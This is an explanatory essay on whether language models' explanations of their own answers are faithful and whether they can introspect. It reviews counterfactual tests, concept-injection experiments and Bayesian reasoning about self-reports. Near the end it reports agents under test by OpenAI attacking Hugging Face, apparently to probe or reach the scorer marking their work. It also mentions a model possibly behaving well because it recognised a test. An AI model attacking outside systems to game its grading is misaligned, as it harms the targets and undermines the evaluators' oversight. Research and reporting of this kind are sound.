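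In a further experiment, the researchers kept updating the explanations during training and made some of them wrong on purpose. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour, and collapsed at 60% or below. This threshold is probably not general, because when they trained Qwen on explanations of a different model, Llama, which were right about Qwen only 53% of the time, Qwen still explained itself better than it explained Llama. They also tried making each training step larger, which changed the model's behaviour a great deal, and coupling became stronger. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this counts against their hypothesis that coupling depends on the explanations staying close to what the model currently does.

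So training can produce explanations that stay accurate as the model changes, at least when the question is whether one known cue affected its behaviour. Nobody has shown that this works for open-ended questions, such as why a model recommended a restaurant.

### Does the explanation leave anything out?

In *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) ask whether an explanation is *sufficient*, and not just helpful. A sufficient explanation contains enough information to account for the model's answer.

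The researchers use the model to test its own explanations. Suppose it answers that a patient probably has heart disease "because he is over sixty and has chest pain". The researchers give this explanation back to the model and prompt it to invent other patients who fit it. They then have the model diagnose these patients. If it diagnoses some of them as healthy, then being over sixty with chest pain was not enough for the diagnosis, and something else about the first patient must have mattered.

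The researchers let the model invent the patients because the result depends on which patients one considers. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if a model's answer can vary among cases with the same explanation, that explanation can be sufficient for one population and insufficient for another. Suppose the model diagnoses heart disease only in smokers. The explanation "he is over sixty and has chest pain" will predict its diagnoses perfectly on a ward where everyone over sixty with chest pain smokes, but not in a town where some of them don't. The researchers judge the explanation against cases the model itself generates, which they call its "beliefs" about possible inputs. These cases reflect what the model treats as likely, which should make the test easier to pass.

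The models' explanations generally failed the test anyway. Larger and more accurate models did not do much better. Where the researchers could also run an ordinary test with a planted factor, the two methods gave consistent results.

This is compatible with the positive case Mayne and colleagues made for explanations, because the two groups set different standards. An explanation that corrects a third of an observer's mistakes is useful but insufficient, because it leaves the other two thirds. Most human explanations would also fail the stricter standard of sufficiency. "I was pleased to see you" does not fully explain Ruth's smile, since she could have been pleased but kept a straight face if her sister had been watching. Tom can take it for granted that her sister wasn't watching, so Ruth leaves that out. An insufficient explanation is misleading only if it omits something the listener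 could not be expected to fill in, such as the fact that the model never diagnoses heart disease in non-smokers.

### Predicting an answer and describing how it came about

An explanation could pass all these tests and still not describe how the model reached its answer. Imagine two models that give the same diagnosis for every possible patient. One adds up points for each risk factor, with many points for age. The other compares the patient with cases that it absorbed in training, and older patients more often resemble the ones who were ill. Both explain a diagnosis by saying "I gave him a lot of points for his age". This would help a doctor equally well to predict either model, but only the first model has any points to give. (A model can similarly explain a sum by the method taught in schools after doing it in another way.)

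The researchers mostly accept this limit. Karvonen and colleagues say that by "explanation" they mean a claim about behaviour that experiments can test, not a description of the model's internal computation. *Necessary or Sufficient?* and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* contain similar warnings. But *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives a common, stricter definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning of the underlying model". People who use this definition and then run counterfactual tests are using the model's behaviour to measure a property they defined in terms of its reasoning process.

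On a behaviour-based account, there is nothing wrong with this. If a model's diagnoses vary with age as they would if age mattered a great deal to it, then age does matter that much to it, and no fact about its activations could show otherwise. The second model's talk of "points" is then at worst an odd way of saying something true. The account does require the explanation to fit a broad pattern. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) similarly examines whether a model's explanation is connected to the structure of its behaviour as well as being plausible.

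On an internal-state account, passing the tests is good evidence that an explanation is true, but it isn't enough to establish it. The tests show that the diagnosis depended on the patient's age, but not what produced it. The explanation "I diagnosed heart disease because I thought he was old enough to be at risk" is true only if the model had a state that amounts to thinking this and that state helped produce the diagnosis. If the number 65 merely made certain words more likely, without anything that counts as a thought about risk, the explanation is false even if it predicts every diagnosis correctly.

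Failures also mean different things on the two accounts. GPT-5.2's explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but it broke that principle when the men and women swapped places. On a behaviour-based account, this is strong evidence that it never had the principle, since having a principle is largely a matter of following it. On an internal-state account, a state representing the principle might have guided the first decision but not the second, as a person may refuse one bribe on principle and accept the next. I doubt this happened, but the swapped dilemma alone isn't enough to rule it out.

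A model can be in a similar position to the man who hoovers early. Suppose it would have answered B without any hint, and the hint also says B. If researchers remove the hint, the answer will stay the same, so by a counterfactual test the hint made no difference. But the model may have relied on the hint when it was there and worked out the answer only when it wasn't. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about whether the model relied on the hint will have to look at the activations.

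Guo and colleagues copied activations from one run of their model into another run, at many places, and measured how much each copy shifted the model's answer and how much it shifted its explanation. Across these places, the correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model that showed coupling, 0.53 in the model they had trained without the penalty, and 0.20 in the original model. This suggests that the coupled model uses some of the same activations to produce its answer and to explain it, which a record of its behaviour could not have shown. But the result was less clear when they looked at the answer the model would have given without the hint, and they say that their account of the mechanism is far from complete.

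For many purposes, it doesn't matter which account is right. A user who wants to know whether the model would recommend the same restaurant to a vegetarian can ask again with that detail changed. It matters more when nobody can run the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that may have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested, without saying so. Researchers can delete a hint from a request, but they may not know which details revealed the test, so they can't be sure that they have removed the model's suspicion.

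## Testing a model's reports against its internal states

Counterfactual tests cannot distinguish two methods that always give the same answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added two numbers, such as 36 and 59, without writing out any steps. They found two parallel paths in its activations. One estimated the size of the answer, and the other worked out its last digit exactly. For 36 and 59, the two paths together gave 95. But when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, then adding the tens.

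The researchers traced the paths in a simplified copy of the model, as they did for the rhyming couplet. If they traced them correctly, the model's explanation looks like confabulation. It is a good account of how to add, and the model's training text must contain thousands like it, but it did not describe what the model had just done. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) treats the case as an example of an inaccurate self-report.

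People cannot fully report how they add either. A woman asked how she knows that 6 and 9 make 15 will probably say that she just knows. If she adds 36 and 59 on paper, she can describe carrying the one, because she did it as a separate step and saw herself do it. The model took no such steps, but if it had written out the sum in a chain of thought, its description would probably have matched what it wrote. So the case does not show that models have less access than people to how they calculate. The model's mistake was to give an explanation when a person might have said that the answer just came to her.

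One wrong report doesn't show that models have no access to their internal states. To test for such access, researchers need to know what state a model is in and ask it a question it can't answer just by repeating what people usually say.

### Reading one's own writing

Researchers testing a model's reports also need to decide what would count as introspection. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) offers a permissive definition, under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed, among other things, to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They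 conclude that it was imitating what human writers say about their work, not introspecting.

They think that another of Gemini's reports does qualify. It concerns the model's *temperature*, a number that a user can set to make the text more or less predictable. The model gives each possible next word a score, and its probability is proportional to

e<sup>score / temperature</sup>

Suppose "grey" is four times as likely as "quivering" at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it is sixteen times as likely, but at 1.5 it is only about two and a half times as likely, so surprising words turn up more often at higher temperatures.

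When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described this as simple and factual, and correctly answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents", and correctly answered "high". It was sometimes wrong, and they did not measure how often.

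The temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the answer, so there was a causal link. But anyone who read the sentence could have made the same judgement. In 2025, Siyuan Song and colleagues objected to the permissive definition on these grounds. They count a process as introspection only if it gives a model information about its internal states more reliably than any process using as little computation could give an outsider without special knowledge of the situation. This definition requires privileged access, which Gemini's judgement about its temperature didn't involve.

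The permissive definition also faces the problem that Davidson's climber raised for reasons. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that it is easy to think of deviant causal processes that should not count. Suppose a model nearly always says that its temperature is low. Raising the temperature makes unlikely answers more likely, so the model will say "high" more often when its temperature is high. The temperature would then cause an accurate report, but only in the way that the climber's wish caused his hands to slip.

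Still, Gemini could hardly have found out its temperature except by inferring it from its own text. The temperature is applied only after the model has computed its scores, so it affects the activations only through the words already chosen. Those who think that people know themselves by self-interpretation will find this method familiar. If Gemini had written the sentence about elephants in a hidden chain of thought, it would even have had evidence that its users lacked, as Ruth does when she talks to herself silently, although an outsider who could read the hidden text could have made the same inference just as well.

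A model can also seem to have privileged access because it resembles itself more than any other model does. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and found that a model predicted itself better than a different model trained on the same task did. Song and colleagues found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to them, and that a model had no further advantage in predicting itself once they accounted for this similarity. Similarly, if Ruth had an identical twin, the twin might be better than Tom at guessing why Ruth smiled, without access to her mind.

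Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, sets four requirements for what he calls introspective awareness:

- *Accuracy*: the model's description of its state is true.
- *Grounding*: if the state had been different, the description would have been different too. "I am a language model" is accurate but may fail this test, because a model can simply have learnt to say it in training.
- *Internality*: the state affects the description directly, and not through text that the model has already written. Gemini's report about its temperature fails this test.
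- *Metacognitive representation*: the model represents the state as a state of its own, and the description comes from that representation.

The last requirement deals with a case that could meet the other three. Suppose researchers alter a model's activations so that it is likely to write "love", then ask it what it is thinking about. It begins with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the next word is "love". The sentence is true, and it would have been different if they had chosen another word. But the model may have registered nothing about itself before it finished the sentence.

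In *Introspective Interpretability*, Li adds that the connection should work in reverse. If developers train a medical model to say that it ignores its users' suggestions, the model should begin to ignore them. This resembles McGeer's point that people can make their self-descriptions true by living up to them. This reverse connection would make a model easier to control, but it would not help anyone find out why the model gave an earlier diagnosis.

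### Injecting a thought

Lindsey tests his requirements by putting a known state into a model and seeing whether the model reports it. He calls the method *concept injection*. It works as follows:

1. Record the model's activations just before it responds to "Tell me about bread". Subtract the average of its activations for the same request about other words. The result is a list of numbers, *v*, that represents bread.
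2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. While the model processes the question and writes its answer, add *v* to its activations at one layer, so that new activations = old activations + α*v*. The number α sets the strength of the injection.
4. Run the same test without an injection, to see how often the model claims to detect one that isn't there.

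An answer counts as a success only if it is coherent, identifies the concept, and reports an injected thought *before* mentioning the concept. The order matters because a model that had already written about bread could have inferred the injection from its own text, as Gemini inferred its temperature.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. It did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

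Lindsey tested whether injections make a model more likely to answer yes in general by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It did not answer yes any more often. An injection of "bread" might also make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought would give it an opportunity to do so. So in another version, Lindsey told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could then have mentioned bread without claiming to detect a thought, but it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

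In some failed trials, the model denied detecting an injected thought in words that the injection had plainly influenced. After an injection of "ocean", it reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained "calm and undisturbed". Stronger injections dominated the answer or made it unintelligible. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. Even when the model succeeded, it often added details about how the thought felt, which Lindsey could not check.

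Another of his experiments bears more closely on whether someone meant to do what they did. He showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but filled in an unrelated answer, such as "bread", in the model's place. When he then asked the model whether it had meant to say this, it typically said the answer was an accident. But if he had injected "bread" into its activations while it was reading the sentence, it was more likely to claim the word as its own, and it might make up a story about why the word had come to mind. Injecting a different word, or injecting "bread" only after the answer, did not have this effect.

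The model therefore seems to check its answer against earlier activations that indicate what it was about to say. Most of Johansson and Hall's participants failed to make a similar check when the experimenters swapped their photographs. But once Lindsey had altered those activations, the model defended a choice it had not made, as the participants had. The experiment worked best at a layer only slightly more than halfway through the model, so this checking probably relies on a different process from the one that detects injected thoughts. A model may also be able to recognise its own words without being able to explain them.

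### The trouble with apples

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both noticed the injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that these are separate achievements. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, from the Qwen and Llama families. At its best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, and Llama in 31.7%. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9%, and Llama in at most 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none.

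When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. The wrong guesses were generally more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts, which suggests that the models were falling back on ordinary words and not dimly making out the right one. (Lindsey noticed something similar. "Apple" and "elephant" were the most common false reports from a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusing requests.)

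Lederman and Mahowald also tested whether models can notice an injection without identifying the injected concept. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, Qwen reported injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, especially when they had injected it at a later layer. Wrong guesses typically appeared about twelve words into the answer, but correct ones could take more than forty. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. If the injection continues, it pushes the model towards writing about the right concept, which the model then names.

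The 55-year-old woman who felt mirth during brain stimulation but could not say what was funny was in a similar position. AK, who named whatever she was looking at, was more like Qwen with its apples. The comparison is imperfect because both patients described an emotion rather than an intrusion into their thoughts.

This evidence doesn't rule out that models sometimes detect the concept itself. A correct answer that comes late may draw on information that was available from the start. Lederman and Mahowald discuss another experiment in which traces of the injected concept remained in a model's stored activations after the injection had stopped. They reply, reasonably, that information can persist in a model without being available to whatever process detects injections. Lindsey had also said that noticing an injection was what most needed explaining, since a model that has noticed one can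 be expected to go on to talk about the concept. So his main result survives, but a model that says "I notice a thought about bread" may have detected an injection and only guessed that the concept was bread.

Even tests of detection need careful controls. At some layers, injections made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. At a layer where its reports about itself stood out more clearly, it still claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. Asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow, it said yes in 16.3% of coherent answers. Qwen reported its own injections at a higher rate than these, so Lederman and Mahowald think some real detection remains. But someone who saw only the successful reports would have greatly overestimated how much Qwen could detect.

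### Odd thoughts and odd requests

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, ask whether models detect changes to their internal states specifically or anything strange. In an added condition, they left the activations alone and wrote strange instructions into the request, such as telling the model it was obsessed with apples. If a model can monitor its own activations, they argue, it should be able to tell such instructions apart from an injection into its activations.

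The open models that Singh and colleagues tested could not reliably tell injected thoughts from manipulated text. When the only options were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B often described the strange instructions as an injected thought. When the researchers added "manipulated text" as a third option, Llama performed near chance and Gemma mostly said that nothing had happened. Qwen2.5-72B had rarely detected injections in the first place.

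This is good evidence that reporting an injection doesn't require a special ability to monitor activations, but weaker evidence that the models lack one. A model could have identified the strange instructions just by reading the request, so its failure to do so may mean that it was bad at the task for some other reason. In Llama's case, the researchers also got their best results by injecting at layer 2, near the beginning of the network, whereas Lindsey's injections worked best much later. A change that early may have effects similar to those of changing the words in the prompt. The researchers could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders cannot alter those models' activations.

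Singh and colleagues also re-examined a different kind of experiment, by Li Ji-An and colleagues. It resembles tests in which patients learn to recognise their own brain activity from a display. The researchers compute a score from a model's activations as it reads a sentence, and label the sentence "high" or "low" accordingly. After seeing many labelled sentences, the model must predict the label for a new one. Models did this better than chance, which seemed to show that they could monitor their activations.

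But many of the sentences described good or bad behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her, and the researchers had chosen a score that tracked the difference. A model could therefore get the labels right by judging the behaviour, without monitoring its own activations. Singh and colleagues removed this shortcut by shuffling the moral labels before working out how to compute the score. The score still depended on the model's activations but no longer had a recognisable meaning. The models' accuracy then fell close to what they would have got by always giving the more common label.

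In another version, the score did not depend on moral labels. A simple classifier that saw only the input, before the model's layers had processed it, predicted the results about as well as the model did. So success in the original experiments did not require privileged access. Failure with the shuffled labels is harder to interpret, because a model might be able to report some of its states but not an arbitrary combination of thousands of numbers.

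According to Singh and colleagues, Uzay Macar and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma-3-27B notices injections through an anomaly-detection mechanism spread across many parts of the model. Adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's activations increased its reports of injected concepts by about 75%, even for concepts not used to find the list, and left the underlying computation largely unchanged. This suggests that the model often detects an injection but doesn't report it. Lederman and Mahowald's measurements suggest the same. In the middle layers, an injection made "yes" far more likely relative to "no" even when the model went on to answer "no", and later layers reversed the effect.

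Lindsey, one of Macar's co-authors, had already suggested that an anomaly detector might explain his results. Their joint work supports his view that something inside the model registers the injection. It does not answer Singh and colleagues' main objection, because a mechanism can detect unusual activations without representing them as the model's own thoughts.

### Can behaviour establish introspection?

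Singh and colleagues think that no improvement to these tests would be enough, so long as they measure only what models report. Their argument has three premises:

1. Introspection, in the strong sense, is a *second-order* process. Its input is a representation of another process in the same system, and it is distinct from that process.
2. A behavioural test shows only what a model reports in various conditions.
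3. An ordinary *first-order* process, which does not represent any other process in the system, could produce the same reports.

Therefore behavioural tests alone cannot establish that a model introspects.

The third premise is plausible because a language model uses its activations in everything it does. When it says that a film review is hostile, it relies on activations that represent the hostility, and people don't usually call this introspection. A report of an injected thought might work the same way, with the activations leading directly to the words, even though the model appears to be describing itself.

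Even if a model has privileged access to its internal states, that doesn't show how it produces its reports. Let *t* be the text a model reads, *h*(*t*) its activations, and *y* the correct report, and let *I*(*a*; *b*) measure how much one learns about *b* from *a*. Privileged access requires *I*(*t*; *y*) to be low and *I*(*h*(*t*); *y*) to be high, meaning that someone who sees only the text can't work out the correct report, but the activations contain the information needed. Concept injection meets this condition because nothing in the text reveals which concept the researcher chose.

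Someone who thinks self-knowledge is self-interpretation can reject the first premise. Singh and colleagues accept a weaker, inferential kind of introspection, and say their argument is about inner monitoring, which the more exciting claims about models seem to require. This is fair, but a model could fail their standard and still give accurate and useful reports.

The second premise needs some care with concept injection, because Lindsey changed the model's activations as well as recording its answers. His experiment therefore shows that a particular internal change caused a particular report, which a conversation alone could not show. It doesn't show what happened between the change and the report.

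The argument is strongest if "establish" means "prove". Astronomers have not proved that there is cadmium in the sun either, but the light they observe would be hard to explain otherwise. Suppose a model could distinguish many kinds of tampering from strange requests, including unfamiliar kinds, and could report how sure it was each time. A first-order explanation would still be possible, but it might need a separate mechanism for each success. Behaviour could then give us good reason to believe in a second-order process before anyone had located it, though current models are a long way from performing this well.

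### Would people pass?

People come close to passing this kind of test for some judgements. Singh and colleagues cite research in which two people do equally well at a task but differ greatly in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. Disturbing certain regions at the front of the brain can also impair people's confidence judgements without making them worse at the task. One would expect these results if judging one's own performance were a second-order process. But much of this evidence is behavioural, which is another reason not to dismiss behavioural evidence about models.

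But knowing how sure you are of an answer is different from knowing why you smiled, and nobody has found a comparable mechanism for knowing one's reasons. People's confidence can rest on superficial cues too. Singh and colleagues mention memory research in which people's judgements of how well they had learnt something depended on cues such as familiarity.

People might also do badly at the other tests. AK mistook a current inside her brain for something funny in front of her, though she might have done better if someone had asked her to choose between the two explanations. A person asked to sort sentences by the activity of an arbitrary set of her neurons would presumably fail, at least without a lot of practice, but that wouldn't show that she couldn't tell when she was in pain. So the test with shuffled labels is useful for checking experimental claims of introspection, but it is too strict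 as a general test of whether someone can introspect.

There is nevertheless a reason to expect more accurate self-reports from people than from models. Children learn to describe their feelings from adults who can see how they are behaving and correct them, for example when they say they aren't tired while falling asleep. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that models begin by learning to predict text that other people wrote, in which "I" almost never refers to the model. Consulting its own activations would not obviously help a model continue an online discussion in which someone describes what she sees with her eyes closed. Later training mostly rewards helpful replies and correct solutions, not accurate descriptions of activations. Something in that later training does seem to matter, though, since Lindsey found that models without it could not reliably distinguish injections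 from ordinary trials.

Researchers can correct models more directly by training them. Singh and colleagues report that Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Demitri Africa trained a Qwen model to detect injections, and that it then detected 95.5% of them with no false alarms. The training may have taught the model to monitor its own states, or only to recognise this one kind of interference. Researchers could test this by checking whether the model also became better at reporting states it wasn't trained to report.

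## When an explanation counts as evidence of the agent's reasons

Experiments can show how often people or language models wrongly explain their own actions under certain conditions, but Tom has only one answer from Ruth. He can't alter anything in her head to see whether she would answer differently. He can still work out how much her answer should change his mind.

An explanation supports the claim that R was the reason only if the agent is more likely to give it when R was the reason than when it was not. (R can be a feeling, such as pleasure, as well as a consideration.) Bayes' theorem, a standard rule of probability, says how much the explanation should count:

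odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(says R, if R was the reason) / P(says R, if R was not the reason)

P stands for probability, and statisticians call the fraction the *likelihood ratio*.

Suppose Tom thinks it equally likely that Ruth smiled because she was pleased to see him and that she smiled for some other reason. The probability that she will say she was pleased is 0.8 if she was and, because she is polite, 0.4 if she wasn't. The ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so if she says she was pleased, the odds that she was go from even to two to one, a probability of two in three. Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 such smiles, 50 come from pleasure, and Ruth says "I was pleased" after 40 of those and 20 of the others, so she is right 40 times out of 60.

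The figure of 0.4 is an average over two cases. Suppose that if Ruth wasn't pleased, she was equally likely to have been posing for the camera or being polite, and that she would say "I was pleased" with a probability of 0.1 if she had been posing and 0.7 if she had been polite. Her answer is then eight times as likely if she was pleased as if she was posing, but hardly more likely than if she was being polite. It is therefore good evidence that she was pleased rather than posing, but almost no evidence that she was pleased rather than polite.

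If Ruth would say she was pleased whatever had made her smile, the likelihood ratio is 1, so her explanation doesn't change the odds and isn't evidence that she was pleased. Tom may still be right to believe her. If he was already 90% sure, because his friends are usually pleased to see him, he should stay 90% sure.

### What moves the ratio

The ratio is high when the explanation would have been different if the cause had been different. P.S., a patient whose surgeon had separated the two halves of his brain, said he had chosen a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. He would presumably have said the same if the right half of his brain had seen a building site instead of snow, so his explanation was no evidence of what that half had seen. People choosing between flats give explanations that are better evidence, because what they say about rent and light varies with how much these things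 affect their choices.

With language models, researchers can estimate both probabilities from counterfactual tests. Users can also use these estimates to interpret an omission. Three of the four models that followed a supposed expert's wrong answer hardly ever credited the expert. Suppose such a model leaves the expert out of 98% of its explanations when he changed its answer, and out of all of them when he didn't. A user learns almost nothing from an explanation that leaves him out, because the omission is nearly as likely when he changed the answer as when he didn't (0.98 against 1). She learns a great deal from one that mentions him, because the model does so only when he changed its answer.

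An explanation is weaker evidence of an agent's reasons if the agent has learnt what good explanations sound like. A small child who has no good reason for hitting his brother will often give a bad one, from which his parents can infer that he had no better one, but an adult can give a plausible reason whether or not it is true. Language models have an enormous number of plausible explanations to imitate. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, recalls the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was and that they could find it in the usual legal databases. ChatGPT was describing a case rather than its own reasons, but the problem is the same, because it could give that answer whether or not the case existed. A fluent explanation can still be true.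 A good doctor knows what a sound diagnosis sounds like, and may also have reached hers by the reasoning she gives.

An agent may also gain by giving a favourable explanation. Suppose the man gets out of bed to hoover either because he will have no time later or because he wants to annoy his neighbour. If the first is his real reason, he gives it 98% of the time and otherwise jokes that he wants to annoy his neighbour. If the second is his real reason, he admits it 30% of the time and otherwise says he will have no time later. Someone who initially thinks the two reasons equally likely should be only about 58% sure of the first after hearing him give it (0.98 out of 1.68), but about 94% sure of the second after hearing him admit it (0.30 out of 0.32). His admissions are rare, but they are much stronger evidence of his reason than his excuses are. A language model doesn't have the man's social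 motive, but rewarding any agent for acceptable explanations can weaken the link between its explanations and the causes of its actions.

Likelihood ratios from independent checks can be multiplied. If Tom sees Ruth go on smiling after the photographer has lowered the camera, and this is three times as likely if she was pleased as if she wasn't, he can multiply that 3 by the 2 from her answer, which turns even odds into six to one. But if her sister then tells him that Ruth was pleased, and knows this only from Ruth, he shouldn't multiply again. Asking a model the same question ten times is a little like asking the sister, because all ten answers could contain the same mistake, though they may show how consistent the model is.

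Better checks on a model use different kinds of evidence, which don't always agree. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models navigating grids written as text. They estimated a model's beliefs about the grid from both its reports and its internal representations, and inferred from its behaviour the value it placed on each action. The models often contained the relevant information more reliably than their behaviour reflected. As a model reasoned, changes in its beliefs did not consistently explain changes in the move it preferred. A model's correct report of where it takes the goal to be may therefore be poor evidence of why it turned left. Okcu and colleagues add that their measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

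### Explanations that name no mechanism

Sarkar argues that the explanations language models give of their own output are not explanations of it at all. When a user asks a model to explain an answer, the model runs again, just as it did to produce the answer. A real explanation, in his sense, would refer to the activations, stored numbers or training data that produced the answer. If the model has no access to these, its explanation cannot reflect them, even inaccurately. The same is true when the user requests the answer and the explanation together. He calls such text an "exoplanation" because it stands outside what it is supposed to explain.

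Sarkar accepts that people's explanations of behaviour rarely mention low-level psychology or neurology, and that they usually work well enough. Ruth doesn't mention her neurons when she tells Tom why she smiled. So the fact that a model's explanation names no mechanism isn't enough to disqualify it. Sarkar's argument also needs the claim that the explanation has no connection with the mechanism. A petrol gauge doesn't show the float or the wires, but its needle moves with the level in the tank. Sarkar thinks models' explanations are like a needle painted on the dial, which would point to "full" even if the tank were empty.

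Experiments have to settle whether a model's explanations are evidence of its reasons, and the results are mixed. When a model explains an answer, it can usually still draw on the activations behind that answer, which are part of what Sarkar says it would need. When Lindsey altered those activations but kept the text the same, the model was more likely to claim a planted word as its own. It doesn't matter much that the model has to run again to explain itself, since Ruth also has to use her brain again to answer Tom. Sarkar's conclusion is a sensible starting point for a user who doesn't know how a model performs on such tests, but he hasn't shown that a model could never do better.

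He suggests that a model asked for an explanation should reply that it is "incapable of explaining my own behaviour", and then offer arguments for and against its answer. This might make users more careful, and the arguments could help them decide whether the answer is right. But the disclaimer would accompany accurate and inaccurate explanations alike, so the disclaimer itself would not help users tell them apart.

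We can also ask too little of an explanation, because a stated reason can justify an action without being the reason the agent acted. A model might recommend a restaurant because it came first in a list, then tell the user that it is quiet. The restaurant is quiet, and that is a good reason to eat there, but it isn't why the model recommended it. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people who ask "Why did you say that?" usually want reasons that would, if true, make the answer make sense, rather than a report on the mechanism, and that a model can supply these in much the same way as a person. The paper is right about what people are asking for, but a model can give such reasons without having acted on them.

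*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* also compares machines with people. Much human decision-making is opaque, so the paper argues that machines should not have to meet a higher standard, and that explanations from Dennett's intentional stance are the right kind for both. Such explanations may be enough for a hungry user, but not for someone who suspects that restaurants can pay to appear at the top of the list.

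### Causes that are not reasons

The comparison with people does not answer Graff's *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025). The paper is about the methods researchers use to explain the output of opaque machine-learning models, not about what chatbots say about themselves. One of these methods might find that an applicant's low income weighed most heavily in a program's decision to refuse her a loan. Graff denies that this finding gives the program's *reason* for refusing. As Sandis observes, mad cow disease can be the reason for a cow's death, but it makes no sense to call it the cow's reason for dying.

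Graff considers two families of views about what a reason explanation is. On causal and dispositional views, it identifies the states that lead an agent to act. But someone who acts for a reason also treats it as counting in favour of the action, and Graff finds it unclear how an opaque model's states could give the model that attitude. On interpretative views, a reason explanation shows why a decision seemed worthwhile from the decision-maker's own perspective. This requires a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, and an explainer who can accurately say why the decision seemed worthwhile. Graff thinks that neither opaque models nor the methods for explaining them meet these conditions. He recommends calling what these methods produce causal explanations, because talk of reasons may lead people to rely on a system too much.

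His conditions don't require anyone to name a mechanism, so Ruth can meet them without knowing that she has neurons. She wants her grandmother to like the picture, thinks a smile will help, and can tell Tom why her grandmother's opinion matters to her.

Graff is replying partly to Zerilli, who argues in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that an explanation in terms of beliefs and aims is often good enough if it tracks what the system does. Graff also opposes a group that includes the philosophers Schmidt and Baum. They consider a person who must decide whether to follow a system's recommendation, such as a doctor who disagrees with its diagnosis. To be responsible for her decision, she needs an explanation of the recommendation, and they think one that gives reasons would suit her best. That seems true, but her need for reasons doesn't ensure that the system has any. Schmidt and Baum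 treat it as a further question whether such explanations can be made to fit AI systems.

Language models are a harder case for Graff than loan programs because they can answer follow-up questions about why something matters. *Against Coercion* (2026) claims that current models already respond to reasons to some extent. Its standard is weak, since an agent meets it if its internal mechanism could recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise in at least some alternative situation, and would then act on it. A model that drops a restaurant on learning about a nightly brass band seems to meet this standard. But a satnav also changes its route when it receives news of a traffic jam, and few people would say that it *recognises* a reason. The paper adds that models have to track their users' reasons, and asks why they should not also respond to their own. One answer is that they may not have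 any, just as an interpreter at a trial has to follow the witness's reasons closely but doesn't need reasons of her own for what the witness did.

If Graff's objection applies to a language model, then "R was its reason" is false whatever R is. The prior odds are zero, and no explanation can raise them, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. There could still be good evidence for the weaker claim that R affected the output. Users often want to know whether it did, and they can ask without using the word "reason".

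### The motive of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated, in part to find out what the agents had been trying to achieve. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to understand the scorer, the program that the agents expected to mark their work, rather than to steal the answers.

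The investigators' main evidence was about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to one another. They used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of this material. It also labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that had joined the attack during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several labels. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents.

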